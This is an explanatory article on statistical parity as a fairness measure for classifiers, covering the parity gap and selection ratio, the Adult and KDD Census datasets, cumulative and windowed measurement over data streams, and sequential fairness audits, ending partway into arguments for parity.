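# Statistical parity in classification: definition, cumulative measurement and accuracy cost

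## What statistical parity measures

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, means that a system gives each group the favourable decision at the same rate. A bank meets it, for instance, when it approves the same percentage of its male and female loan applicants. It was one of the first measures of fairness that machine learning researchers adopted, and it is still among the most popular. The calculation doesn't include whether the people who got the favourable decision would have repaid the loan or done well in the job. Leaving out these outcomes makes parity easy to check, but it also causes most of the dispute about the measure, because a classifier that predicts the true outcomes well will usually violate parity when the groups differ in those outcomes.

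### Classifiers, groups and rates

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as approve and refuse. In a common design, a model uses facts about a person to compute a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that score into a yes or a no. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) describes this design for credit and insurance. If a high score means a good prospect, a lower threshold means more approvals.

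The protected attribute is the characteristic that divides people into groups, such as sex or ethnicity. The protected group is the one the measure is meant to protect from disadvantage. Each group has a selection rate, the share of its members who receive the favourable prediction, and a base rate, the share whose true outcome is positive.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, with 600 in group 1 and 400 in group 2, the protected group. Half of group 1 and 30% of group 2 would repay a loan, so the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. A perfect predictor, meaning a classifier that makes no mistakes, approves only the 420 applicants who would repay, 300 from group 1 and 120 from group 2, so its selection rates equal the base rates.

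Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier gets right. Used alone, it can make a useless rule look better than it is. A lender that refused everybody would be right about the 580 applicants who would default and would score 58%, without finding a single good borrower. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on the actual positives (here 0%) and the accuracy on the actual negatives (here 100%), so this lender gets 50%, the same as a coin toss. The correction matters most under class imbalance, when one class is much larger than the other.

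### The gap and the ratio

Formally, statistical parity says that the prediction is statistically independent of the group. If Ŷ = 1 stands for the favourable prediction, then P(Ŷ = 1 | group) must have the same value whichever group one looks at. The usual way to measure a departure from this is to subtract one selection rate from the other:

parity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | non-protected group) − P(Ŷ = 1 | protected group)

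*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses this sign convention. The gap runs from −1 to 1, and zero means parity. A positive gap means that the protected group gets the favourable decision less often, and a negative gap means that it does so more often. At 1, the classifier selects everyone outside the protected group and nobody in it. Some papers, including *Continuous Fair SMOTE* (Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025), take the absolute value, which doesn't show which group is selected less often.

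The alternative is to divide:

selection ratio = lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate

The ratio runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means parity. If the classifier selects nobody, the gap is 0 and the ratio is undefined.

The lender's perfect predictor fails the parity test, with a gap of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points, and a ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. It also fails the four-fifths threshold, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation under which the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. With an approval rate of 50% in group 1, the lender would need to approve at least 40% of group 2, or 160 people, but the perfect predictor approves only 120. The largest gap the threshold allows is one fifth of the higher selection rate, so it varies from 10 points when that rate is 50% to 2 points when it is 10%.

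The parity gap comes from research on discrimination in data mining. Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, wanted to learn from records of past decisions that were biased by gender or race. They modified naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, to make its predictions independent of a sensitive attribute, and they measured the remaining dependence by the difference in selection rates. This difference is the parity gap, which Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) call the Calders-Verwer score in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*.

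*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines the condition under the name "statistical parity" and argues that parity alone is not enough. In one of its examples, an advertising network sorts visitors to a website into categories so that a bank can choose which credit card to show them. Such a system has more than two possible outcomes, so the definition compares the two groups' whole distributions. The distance between the distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' chances of receiving each outcome. Parity holds "up to bias ε" if this distance is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε. For example, if members of one group see three card offers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and members of the other see them with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, the distance is half of 20 + 0 + 20, or 20 percentage points. With only two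 outcomes, the distance equals the absolute value of the parity gap.

Independence works in both directions, as Dwork and colleagues pointed out, so under parity an observer who learns a person's outcome learns nothing about the person's group. In the lender example, group 2 makes up 40% of all applicants but only 120 of the perfect predictor's 420 approvals, or 28.6%. An outsider who hears that somebody got a loan can therefore lower the probability that this person belongs to group 2 from 40% to 28.6%. Under parity it would stay at 40%. Parity is thus equivalent to proportional representation among those selected, as Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove algebraically in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. They are interested in the equivalence because Dutch institutions check for proportional representation when they look for indirect discrimination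 in how an authority picks people for closer investigation.

### No true outcomes required

To compute the gap, an auditor needs four counts: the size of each group and the number of favourable decisions in each. The auditor must therefore know which group each person belongs to, even if the classifier never uses that information. Defrance and De Bie (2023) write the selection rate as the sum of true and false positives divided by the number of cases. Correct and mistaken approvals count equally, so the auditor does not need to know who repaid. This is useful to lenders because repayment takes years to observe, and they never observe it for the applicants they refuse.

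This convenience has a drawback, which an invented example in the paper by Bargh and colleagues illustrates. A mortgage bank has 6,000 applicants with long work experience, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young applicants, the protected group, a tenth of whom repay on time. The table compares three classifiers the bank might use. Each cell gives the figure for the experienced group first, then the figure for the young group. The accuracies are calculated from the counts in the example.

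| | Selection rate | Share of repayers approved | Share of non-repayers approved | Accuracy, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 59% |
| Classifier B | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 70% |
| Classifier C | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 81% |

Classifiers A and C both have a parity gap of zero, and their selection rates alone don't distinguish them. But A does no better than selecting each applicant at random with a 30% probability, while C finds most of the good borrowers.

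Unlike parity, two other common conditions depend on the true outcomes. Equal opportunity requires a classifier to select people with a positive true outcome at the same rate in each group. Equalized odds also requires it to select people with a negative true outcome at the same rate in each group, so that false positive rates are equal. Classifier B meets both conditions but fails parity by about 9 points. Classifier C meets parity and equal opportunity but not equalized odds, since it wrongly approves a larger share of the young non-repayers. Classifier A meets all three conditions because its decisions don't depend on anyone's likelihood of repaying.

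The reason B fails parity lies in how a selection rate comes about. It is a weighted average of the two approval rates, and the weights depend on the base rate:

selection rate = base rate × share of positives selected + (1 − base rate) × share of negatives selected

For the experienced group this gives 0.33 × 0.7 + 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.43, and for the young group 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34. Classifier B approves repayers at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for non-repayers, but the young group has a smaller share of repayers, so a smaller share of its members is approved. The lender's perfect predictor is the limiting case, approving every repayer and no defaulter in either group. It satisfies equalized odds exactly, and its gap of 20 points is the difference between the base rates.

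Because the formula uses only groups and yes-or-no labels, it applies to datasets as well as classifiers. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) defines the two uses separately. For a dataset, the recorded labels replace the predictions. In the paper's example of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, so the dataset has a gap of 40 percentage points before anyone trains a model on it.

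### Two census datasets

Much of the experimental work on parity uses two datasets from the US Census Bureau. Adult contains 48,842 people from the Current Population Survey of March 1994. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker prepared and donated it to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The task is to use facts such as age, education, occupation and weekly hours to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. KDD Census, or Census-Income, is larger, with 299,285 people from the surveys of 1994 and 1995. Its task is nearly the same, but the income figure comes from a different field of the survey. In both datasets, high income is the favourable class, and researchers most often choose sex as the protected attribute, with women as the protected group.

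The table gives the measures that Lammers and colleagues report for both datasets. The rates for men and women can be calculated from the gap and the ratio.

| | Adult | KDD Census |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,842 | 299,285 |
| Share with high income | 23.93% | 6.20% |
| Men with high income | 30.4% | 10.2% |
| Women with high income | 10.9% | 2.5% |
| Parity gap | 19.45 points | 7.63 points |
| Selection ratio | 0.36 | 0.25 |
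| One minus the ratio | 64.03% | 74.96% |

Published figures for KDD Census vary slightly depending on how researchers handle missing values. After Le Quy and colleagues clean the data, 284,556 people remain, and 10.03% of the men and 2.51% of the women have high incomes.

The classes in KDD Census are so imbalanced that a classifier predicting a low income for everyone is 93.8% accurate, compared with 76.1% on Adult. On both datasets, this classifier has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a parity gap of zero. If an experiment on these data reports only plain accuracy and a small parity gap, its classifier may therefore predict a high income for hardly anyone.

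The 19.45-point gap in Adult is partly a product of where the makers of the dataset drew the income line, and so are the gaps of classifiers trained on it. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced this in *Retiring Adult* by rebuilding the dataset, which more than 300 papers on fairness had used, from the original census records. The line of $50,000 was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. It falls at the 76th percentile of the whole population, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Because few women are above the line, their class is easy to predict. A standard logistic regression is right for 92.7% of the women and for 85% of the whole dataset. When Ding and colleagues moved the line in steps from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained a new classifier each time, both the accuracy and the parity gap changed substantially.

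A classifier does not necessarily reproduce the gap in its training data either. Kamishima and colleagues describe a naive Bayes model trained on part of the Adult dataset, where the gap was 0.19 in the labels and about 0.34 in the predictions. Women with high incomes were a small minority of the records, and the model, which fits general patterns better than rare ones, classed too many of them as low earners. Removing sex from the training data reduced the gap only to 0.28, because other attributes carry much of the same information. When Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on the full dataset, the gap was slightly smaller in the predictions than in the labels, at 0.165.

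### Why the gap and the ratio can disagree

By the gap, Adult is the more unequal of the two datasets. By the ratio it is KDD Census, where a woman is only a quarter as likely as a man to have a high income, while in Adult she is a little over a third as likely. Neither figure is wrong. A line of algebra connects them:

size of the gap = higher selection rate × (1 − selection ratio)

The gap is 19.45 points for Adult (30.4% × 0.64) and 7.63 points for KDD Census (10.2% × 0.75). It cannot exceed the higher of the two rates, so it must be small when the favourable outcome is rare, however unevenly that outcome is distributed. A lender that approves 2% of one group and 1% of the other has a gap of one point and a ratio of 0.5. A lender that approves 92% and 91% has the same gap but a ratio of 0.99.

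Counting unfavourable decisions instead of favourable ones only reverses the sign of the gap, but it can change the ratio. The lender's perfect predictor refuses 50% of group 1 and 70% of group 2, so the gap is still 20 points, but the ratio is 0.71 instead of the 0.6 for approvals. In KDD Census, 89.8% of the men and 97.5% of the women have a low income, a ratio of 0.92. The same dataset is far below the four-fifths threshold when one counts high incomes and well above it when one counts low ones, so anybody who reports a ratio has to say which outcome it refers to.

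Whether to use the difference or the ratio depends on the question. The difference can be read as a number of people. If women had high incomes at the same rate as men, 195 more women in every thousand would have a high income in Adult, and 76 more in KDD Census. The ratio compares one person's chances with another's, and it stays informative when few people are selected. Kamiran and Calders chose the difference because its meaning is clear and the standard statistical tests for two proportions use it, but they conceded that similar arguments exist for a ratio.

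### Conditional statistical parity

A gap across a whole population may disappear or reverse when we compare people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose a university has two departments. Engineering admits 60% of its applicants and history admits 20%, both without regard to sex. A hundred men apply, 80 to engineering and 20 to history. A hundred women also apply, 20 to engineering and 80 to history.

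| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| History | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both departments | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

The university as a whole has a gap of 24 points, although each department has a gap of zero. If engineering had admitted 13 of the 20 women and history 20 of the 80, women would have had the higher admission rate in both departments but the lower rate overall, at 33% against 52%. This reversal is Simpson's paradox, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives as the theoretical justification for a weaker form of the measure.

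That weaker form, conditional statistical parity, requires equal selection rates only among people with the same value of certain "legitimate" factors, here the choice of department. *The Fairness Field Guide* counts a factor as legitimate if ethics, the law or both can justify its use. In the criminal court example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), the system should detain equal proportions of black and white defendants among those with the same number of prior convictions.

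The result then depends on which factors are counted as legitimate. If teachers had steered girls away from engineering, a comparison within departments would show no gap and would miss the effect of that steering. Controlling for too many factors also leaves so few people in each comparison that almost any difference could be due to chance.

### Several groups and small groups

The gap and the ratio compare two groups, but attributes such as ethnicity have many values. Kamiran and Calders therefore merge everyone outside the protected group into one group, which can hide larger gaps. Suppose that 50 of the 600 people in the lender's group 1 belong to a small minority, and that the lender approves 5 of them and 295 of the other 550. The gap between group 2 and everyone else is still 20 points, but the lender approves 10% of the small minority and 53.6% of the majority, a gap of 43.6 points.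 A stricter approach is to compute each group's selection rate separately and report the largest gap between any two groups, or the lowest rate divided by the highest.

A third way is to measure the overall dependence between prediction and group. Kamishima and colleagues use mutual information, a quantity from information theory that is zero exactly when two variables are independent and that works for any number of groups. For the lender's perfect predictor, it is 0.02 when computed with natural logarithms, which is much harder to interpret than 20 percentage points. It also weights each group by its size, so a very small group can fare badly without changing the total much. Reporting the largest gap counts every group equally, but the result may then depend on a few people.

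This is a problem of sampling error. A selection rate computed from a limited number of decisions differs by chance from the rate that the same system would show in the long run. The usual standard error of the gap is

√( q₁(1 − q₁)/n₁ + q₂(1 − q₂)/n₂ )

where q₁ and q₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups. For the lender, with 600 and 400 applicants, this is 0.031, and a 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.20 reaches from about 0.14 to 0.26. With 60 and 40 applicants and the same selection rates, the interval reaches from 0.01 to 0.39, which is compatible with almost no disparity and with a very large one. In the table of ten job applicants even a gap of 40 points is compatible with none.

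The formula is an approximation that works badly when groups are small or selection rates are close to 0 or 1, as they are for women in KDD Census. Ding and colleagues therefore report their gaps with Newcombe intervals, which are designed for the difference between two proportions. FAccT's *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml* explains that Themis-ml, a software toolkit for fairness, prints a confidence interval with each gap by default. A pass or fail on the four-fifths threshold doesn't show this uncertainty, even though the result can depend on one applicant. For example, if two groups have 20 applicants each and one group has ten approvals, the other needs eight to pass the test and would fail with seven.

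## How statistical parity is accumulated over time

The gap in the previous section describes one batch of decisions. But a bank decides on applications as they come in, and over the years it retrains its model and its applicants change. The size of the gap then depends on which decisions the calculation includes. Cumulative statistical parity includes every decision the system has made, from the first to the latest.

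### Classifying a stream

A data stream is a sequence of cases that arrive one by one, each of which needs a decision on arrival. Researchers usually simulate one with a "test-then-train" procedure, in which the current model predicts the class of each new case and is then updated with the case's true label before the next one arrives. The model needs these updates because of concept drift, a change over time in the distribution the cases come from. For instance, after interest rates rise, people who would once have repaid a loan may default.

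An update that improves accuracy can also widen the parity gap, so a classifier that starts at parity may not stay there. In *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*, Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021) therefore require a learner to be fair throughout the stream.

Real lenders learn the true labels much later, if at all. That affects how well a model can learn, but not how one measures parity.

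### The cumulative gap

Let N₁(t) and N₂(t) be the numbers of people from the non-protected and the protected group who have arrived by time t, and let A₁(t) and A₂(t) be the numbers of them who got the favourable prediction. The definition by Iosifidis and colleagues is then

cumulative gap = A₁(t) / (N₁(t) + l) − A₂(t) / (N₂(t) + l)

Each prediction counts as the model of that moment made it. Nobody goes back to score old applicants with today's model.

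The correction term l is a small positive number that prevents division by zero before the first member of each group has arrived. With l = 1, the gap after one approved man and no women is 1/2 − 0/1 = 0.5 instead of undefined. The correction becomes negligible as the counts grow, but it distorts the result while one group is small. If a classifier has approved half of 900 men and half of 10 women, the formula gives 450/901 − 5/11, or about 0.045, instead of zero. Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Online Decision Trees with Fairness*, define the same measure from the numbers of approved and refused people in each group and leave out the correction.

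The calculation takes little time and memory because a program only keeps four running counters and adds to one or two of them after each decision. It does not have to store or reread past cases, which stream learners often cannot do.

Iosifidis and colleagues argue for counting from the beginning because discrimination that looks negligible at any one moment can add up. Their example is the pay gap between black and white college graduates in the United States, which is small when they are first hired and grows over the years. The argument holds for the number of people affected. If a lender gets 1,000 applications a month from each group and approves 31% of the unprotected group and 29% of the protected group, the protected group gets 20 fewer approvals each month and 240 fewer over a year. But the cumulative gap stays at 2 percentage points from the first month to the twelfth, because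 it is an average of equal monthly gaps.

A longer record makes a small gap easier to tell from chance. For a gap of 2 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 8 points with 500 decisions per group, and from 1.4 to 2.6 points with 50,000.

### Chunks, windows and decay

The alternative is to count only recent decisions. A chunk-based measure cuts the stream into consecutive blocks and computes a separate gap for each. A sliding window always covers the last W cases, so each new case pushes out the oldest. The same counters give both:

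recent gap = [A₁(t) − A₁(t − W)] / [N₁(t) − N₁(t − W)] − [A₂(t) − A₂(t − W)] / [N₂(t) − N₂(t − W)]

A sliding window applies this formula after every case, while a chunk-based measure applies it only at t = W, 2W, 3W, .... Chunks need no extra storage because the program can reset its counters at the end of each one, but a window has to keep the last W decisions. Both measures are noisy if W is small or if one group has few members among the W cases. Iosifidis and colleagues also built a version of their learner that corrects the gap within chunks of 1,000 cases. It left a larger cumulative gap than the other version on most of their datasets, which is not very surprising, since only the other version was designed to control that gap.

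One can also let old decisions fade gradually. After each decision about a member of a group, the program replaces the group's selection rate by λ times the old rate plus (1 − λ) times the new decision, which counts as 1 or 0. With λ = 0.999, decisions older than a few thousand cases hardly matter. Wang, Saxena and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams*, put a decay factor into cumulative parity too, but in a different place:

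new value = (1 − λ) × cumulative gap + λ × previous value

The cumulative gap in this formula weights all past decisions equally, so the decay factor smooths the measure without discounting older decisions. The smoothed measure responds to a change later than the plain cumulative gap does.

### Three worked examples

The differences between these measures are easiest to see in invented streams of two blocks each. The last column of the table gives the number of extra approvals that would bring the protected group's rate up to the other group's. Iosifidis and colleagues use this number to decide how far to lower the threshold for the protected group:

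approvals owed = N₂(t) × A₁(t) / N₁(t) − A₂(t)

| Stream | Block | Non-protected group approved | Protected group approved | Gap within the block | Cumulative gap | Approvals owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 1 | Second | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0 | 0.10 | 200 |
| 2 | First | 4,000 of 10,000 | 4,000 of 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
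| 2 | Second | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 200 |
| 3 | First | 540 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Second | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 0 | 0.32 | 320 |

In stream 1, the classifier approves the two groups at different rates in the first block and at the same rate afterwards. The second block only halves the cumulative gap, because the protected group is still 200 approvals short while the number of applicants has doubled. More blocks at parity would shrink the gap further, to 0.02 after ten blocks, but would never bring it to zero. To close the gap within the second block, the classifier would have to approve 70% of the protected group and 50% of the other.

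Anyone who enforces cumulative parity after a period of bias must therefore favour the protected group for a while. This benefits later applicants, but the 200 who lost out in the first block get nothing, and some later applicants from the other group may lose a place because of a bias they had no part in. People may be more likely to see this as fair compensation if they think of discrimination as a wrong done to a group rather than to individuals. A chunk-based measure avoids this question because it treats each block separately, so bias in one block does not have to be offset in later ones.

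The correction can also overshoot. In *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naïve Bayes*, Badar, Fisichella and colleagues (2022) point out that the learner of Iosifidis and colleagues has a protected group fixed in advance, so it cannot correct discrimination against the other group if that develops. Their own classifier applies a correction when the cumulative gap exceeds a tolerance set by the user, and they designed it to correct discrimination in both directions.

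Stream 2 has the same two kinds of block in the opposite order, with a longer history. After 10,000 decisions per group at parity, a gap of 20 points opens, and 1,000 decisions per group later the cumulative gap is still below 2 points. It would take about 3,300 decisions per group to reach 5 points and 10,000 to reach 10. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, state the general rule that the t-th observation can change a running average by at most 1/t. The longer a system has been running, the less its cumulative gap reflects its present behaviour. By the end of the second block, a window of 2,000 cases would show the full 20 points, and the fading rates described above, with λ = 0.999, would show about 13.

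The number of approvals owed does not shrink in this way. It is 200 in both streams, although the final gap is 0.10 in one and 0.018 in the other, so it makes sense to report it next to the gap. But an earlier surplus can still hide a new shortfall. If the classifier in stream 2 had approved 42% of the protected group in the first block instead of 40%, the surplus of 200 approvals would exactly cancel the later shortfall. The cumulative gap would then be zero at the end of a block in which the classifier approved 50% of one group and 30% of the other.

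In stream 3 the classifier approves both groups at the same rate, first 60% and then 20%, but the cumulative gap is 32 percentage points. This is because most of the non-protected group applied during the 60% period and most of the protected group during the 20% period. The gap is the difference in timing multiplied by the difference in approval rates, (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.32. The calculation is the same as for the university with two departments, with periods in place of departments. A learner that enforced cumulative parity would now have to give the protected group 320 extra approvals, although no one in that group had a lower chance of approval than a person from the other group who applied at the same time.

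Whether the 32 points indicate discrimination depends on why the approval rate fell. A lender who ran short of funds may have treated everybody alike, but one who tightened the rules because members of the protected group had started to apply was discriminating, and a measure computed separately for each block would not detect this. For example, averaging the gaps of the blocks with fixed weights gives zero in stream 3. This average measures conditional statistical parity with the period as the legitimate factor, and judging whether the period is legitimate requires knowing why the approval rate changed.

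### When base rates shift

The approval rates in these streams change for unstated reasons. They can change even if the classifier doesn't, because a group's selection rate depends on its base rate. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) worked out what happens when base rates change by different amounts in different groups. They assume that the classifier stays the same and that people with the same group and true outcome keep the same distribution of features. For example, young borrowers who will repay have the same distribution of features as before, but they now make up a larger share of young borrowers.

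Under this assumption the classifier goes on selecting the same share of the positives and the same share of the negatives in each group. Equal opportunity and equalized odds therefore survive the shift. Parity generally does not, because the selection rates move:

change in selection rate = change in base rate × (share of positives selected − share of negatives selected)

Classifier C in the mortgage example approves 30% of each group. Among the young, it approves 70% of repayers and about 26% of non-repayers. If the share of repayers among the young rises from 10% to 20%, their approval rate goes up by 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.26), or 4.4 points. It is then higher than the other group's by that amount, although the classifier still approves 70% of repayers in both groups.

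Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier can satisfy parity both before and after such a shift only if it selects positives and negatives at the same rate within each group, which makes it useless, or if the shifts happen to change both groups' approval rates by the same amount. For classifier C, a rise of 10 points among the young would have to be matched by a rise of 7.4 points among the experienced. Equal rises of 10 points would break parity by taking the approval rates to 34.4% and 36%.

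In a test on synthetic data, the parity gap of a fixed classifier rose from almost zero to more than 20 points as the shift increased, while the gap in equalized odds stayed near 3 points. The data were generated to satisfy the assumption, so the test confirms the algebra but does not show how often real populations behave this way. If borrowers' features also change, for instance because applicants learn what raises their scores, the error rates can drift too.

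Keeping parity under such shifts requires adjusting the thresholds repeatedly. Asiaee and Aryan's method estimates the new base rates from unlabelled cases and then resets each group's threshold. On the Adult dataset, resampled to create a moderate shift, the method reduced the parity gap from 18.9 points to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. On the synthetic data, the same kind of adjustment raised the gap in equalized odds from about 3 points to 15.

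### Sequential tests and run-time monitors

Repeated testing for parity raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests each month's decisions at the 5% significance level, a system at perfect parity has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in 20 months. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that an auditor can consult after every decision without this increase in false alarms.

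The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the system is fair. Before each pair of decisions, one from each group, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5, and the pair then multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (decision for group 1 − decision for group 2)

where a favourable decision counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0. With λ = 0.4, the factor is 1.4 if only the person from group 1 succeeds, 0.6 if only the person from group 2 does, and 1 if both get the same answer. Under parity the expected factor is 1 whatever the stake, so the money has no tendency to grow. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that it will ever reach 20 units with a probability of at most 5%. An auditor who sees it reach 20 can stop and reject parity, no matter how often he or she has looked before.

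If the selection rates are 50% and 30%, a constant stake of 0.4 brings the money to 20 units after roughly 73 pairs at the average rate of growth. A real auditor doesn't know the best stake in advance. The method learns it from the earlier decisions, which takes more time. For a gap of size Δ and a significance level α, Chugg and colleagues show that the expected number of pairs is at most of the order of

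(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α))

By this formula, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 170 times as many decisions as detecting a 20-point gap. The same order of delay has also been proved for a gap that opens in the middle of a stream and stays open, but the proof does not cover a gap that closes again.

Parity almost never holds exactly, so on a long enough stream of data the basic test would reject almost any system. A variant therefore tests whether the gap exceeds a tolerance. The experiments, on credit, census and insurance data, tested equal opportunity, but the mathematics also applies to parity because both conditions compare two averages. Repeating a conventional test without correction sometimes detected a gap sooner, but it also produced very many false alarms.

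*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) deals with an outside auditor who wants to reach a verdict on a deployed classifier with as few queries as possible. An auditor who can see the scores behind the decisions has more information, but a test on scores is only a proxy for a test of the yes-or-no decisions.

A monitor, unlike a test, reports an estimate of the gap and its uncertainty at every step. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors for systems whose inner workings are unknown. Their pointwise error bounds are reliable at any single moment, and their wider uniform bounds are reliable at all moments together. Cano and colleagues give formulas for the simplest case, a selection rate that never changes. By these formulas, the 95% bounds after 1,000 decisions about one group are about 4 percentage points either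 side of the estimate in the pointwise version and 9 in the uniform one. Cano and colleagues also note that no monitor can bound the long-run average of a system that may change in any way, because its behaviour could reverse at any time.

An alarm would be pointless early in a stream of decisions, when a few outcomes can produce a large gap. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a company has hired one of three candidates from one group and two of three from the other, so the gap in hiring rates is one third after only six decisions. A bias that persists after 1,000 decisions would be a reason for an alarm.

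Another design adds up the evidence from successive windows. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for models that predict clinical risk, compares patients who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes, with commercially insured patients in rolling windows of 1,200. It tracks equalized odds, but the rule would work for the parity gap too:

new sum = max(0, old sum + gap in this window − normal gap − 0.005)

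An alarm goes off when the sum reaches a threshold of at least 0.15. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, years of small parity gaps cannot offset a new bias. With a normal gap of zero and a threshold of 0.15, a single window with a parity gap of 20 points would trigger the alarm, whereas the cumulative gap in stream 2 barely changed. A lower threshold shortens the delay before an alarm but produces more false alarms.

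Software for such monitoring is starting to appear. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) defines parity up to a tolerance, along with conditional parity and equalized odds, as properties that a program can check while a system runs. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a tool that lets users describe such properties in a concise formal language. They see it as a way to provide the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-stakes systems.

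### Accumulating over boosting rounds

"Cumulative" parity has another meaning that involves no stream. Boosting is a method that trains many simple classifiers in succession on the same data and combines their votes. After each round it increases the weight of the cases that the latest classifier got wrong, so that the next one concentrates on them. AdaFair, a boosting method by Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting*, also takes the parity gap into account. After round j it computes

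cumulative gap after round j = selection rate of the non-protected group under classifiers 1 to j − selection rate of the protected group under classifiers 1 to j

where classifiers 1 to j vote together on the training data. If the gap is 0.20 to the disadvantage of women, AdaFair multiplies the weight of every woman whom the latest classifier got wrong by an extra 1.2. It does so whether the mistake was a wrongful refusal or a wrongful approval. If the gap has the opposite sign, the men get the extra weight.

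The researchers compared AdaFair with a version that uses only the latest classifier's gap. Without accumulation, the finished model's parity gap was larger on all four datasets, by 31% on Adult, 15% on KDD Census, 15% on Compas (records of defendants in Florida) and 12% on a bank's marketing data. The paper does not make clear whether these are relative increases or percentage points. The difference is probably because a single simple classifier can favour one group heavily, so its gap varies widely from round to round and the extra weights change with it. The gap of the combined vote is steadier, and it is the one that matters because the combined vote makes the decisions. The problems with compensation and changing applicants do not arise here, because the same people are in the training data in every round.

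### Accumulating over score thresholds

In the remaining use of the word, it belongs to the cumulative distribution function. For scores, this function F(s) gives the share of a group whose score is at most s. If a lender approves everyone with a score above s, the selection rate is 1 − F(s), and the parity gap at that threshold is

gap at threshold s = F₂(s) − F₁(s)

where F₁ belongs to the non-protected group and F₂ to the protected group. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, define parity for a model that predicts a number by requiring that the largest absolute difference between the two functions be zero. The classifier would then satisfy parity wherever the lender put the threshold.

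This is much stricter than parity at one threshold. Suppose 80% of group 1 score above 0.3, 50% above 0.5 and 20% above 0.7, while the figures for group 2 are 60%, 50% and 40%. At a threshold of 0.5, the gap is zero. If the lender lowers the threshold to 0.3, group 2's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower than group 1's, and at 0.7 it is 20 points higher.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists several statistics researchers have used to compare the scores of two groups. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest absolute gap between the groups' positive classification rates at any threshold. The Wasserstein distance, for scores between 0 and 1, is the average absolute gap over all thresholds. The Mann-Whitney statistic reflects how often a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, and it can indicate perfect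 balance even when the two distributions differ.

Comparing average scores is riskier still. In *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) train classifiers on a stream with a penalty on differences between the groups' mean scores, which can be computed from running sums. They warn that equal means do not imply equal selection rates. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9, both means are 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second.

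## Arguments and surveys on whether equal selection rates are fair

Researchers disagree sharply about whether equal selection rates are fair. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the paper by Dwork and colleagues, argued against parity in a blog post, *approaching fairness* (2016). He allowed that parity may be reasonable for some applications, but called any paper that adopts it as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed". In *Group Fairness* (2021), Räz re-examined the arguments of Hardt and his co-authors and found the case against parity "rather weak".

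### The case for parity

Foulds and Pan (2020) observe in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* that many researchers use parity but few defend it. The best reason to use it is that the recorded outcomes may not be trustworthy. One of their examples is St George's, a London medical school that developed a program around 1980 to screen its applicants. The developers adjusted the program until its scores correlated more than 90% with the selection panel's. By imitating the panel, it gave women and ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview. A perfect copy of the panel would satisfy equalized odds if the panel's decisions were treated as the correct outcomes. The parity gap doesn't depend on those outcomes, so it would still show the difference in interview rates.

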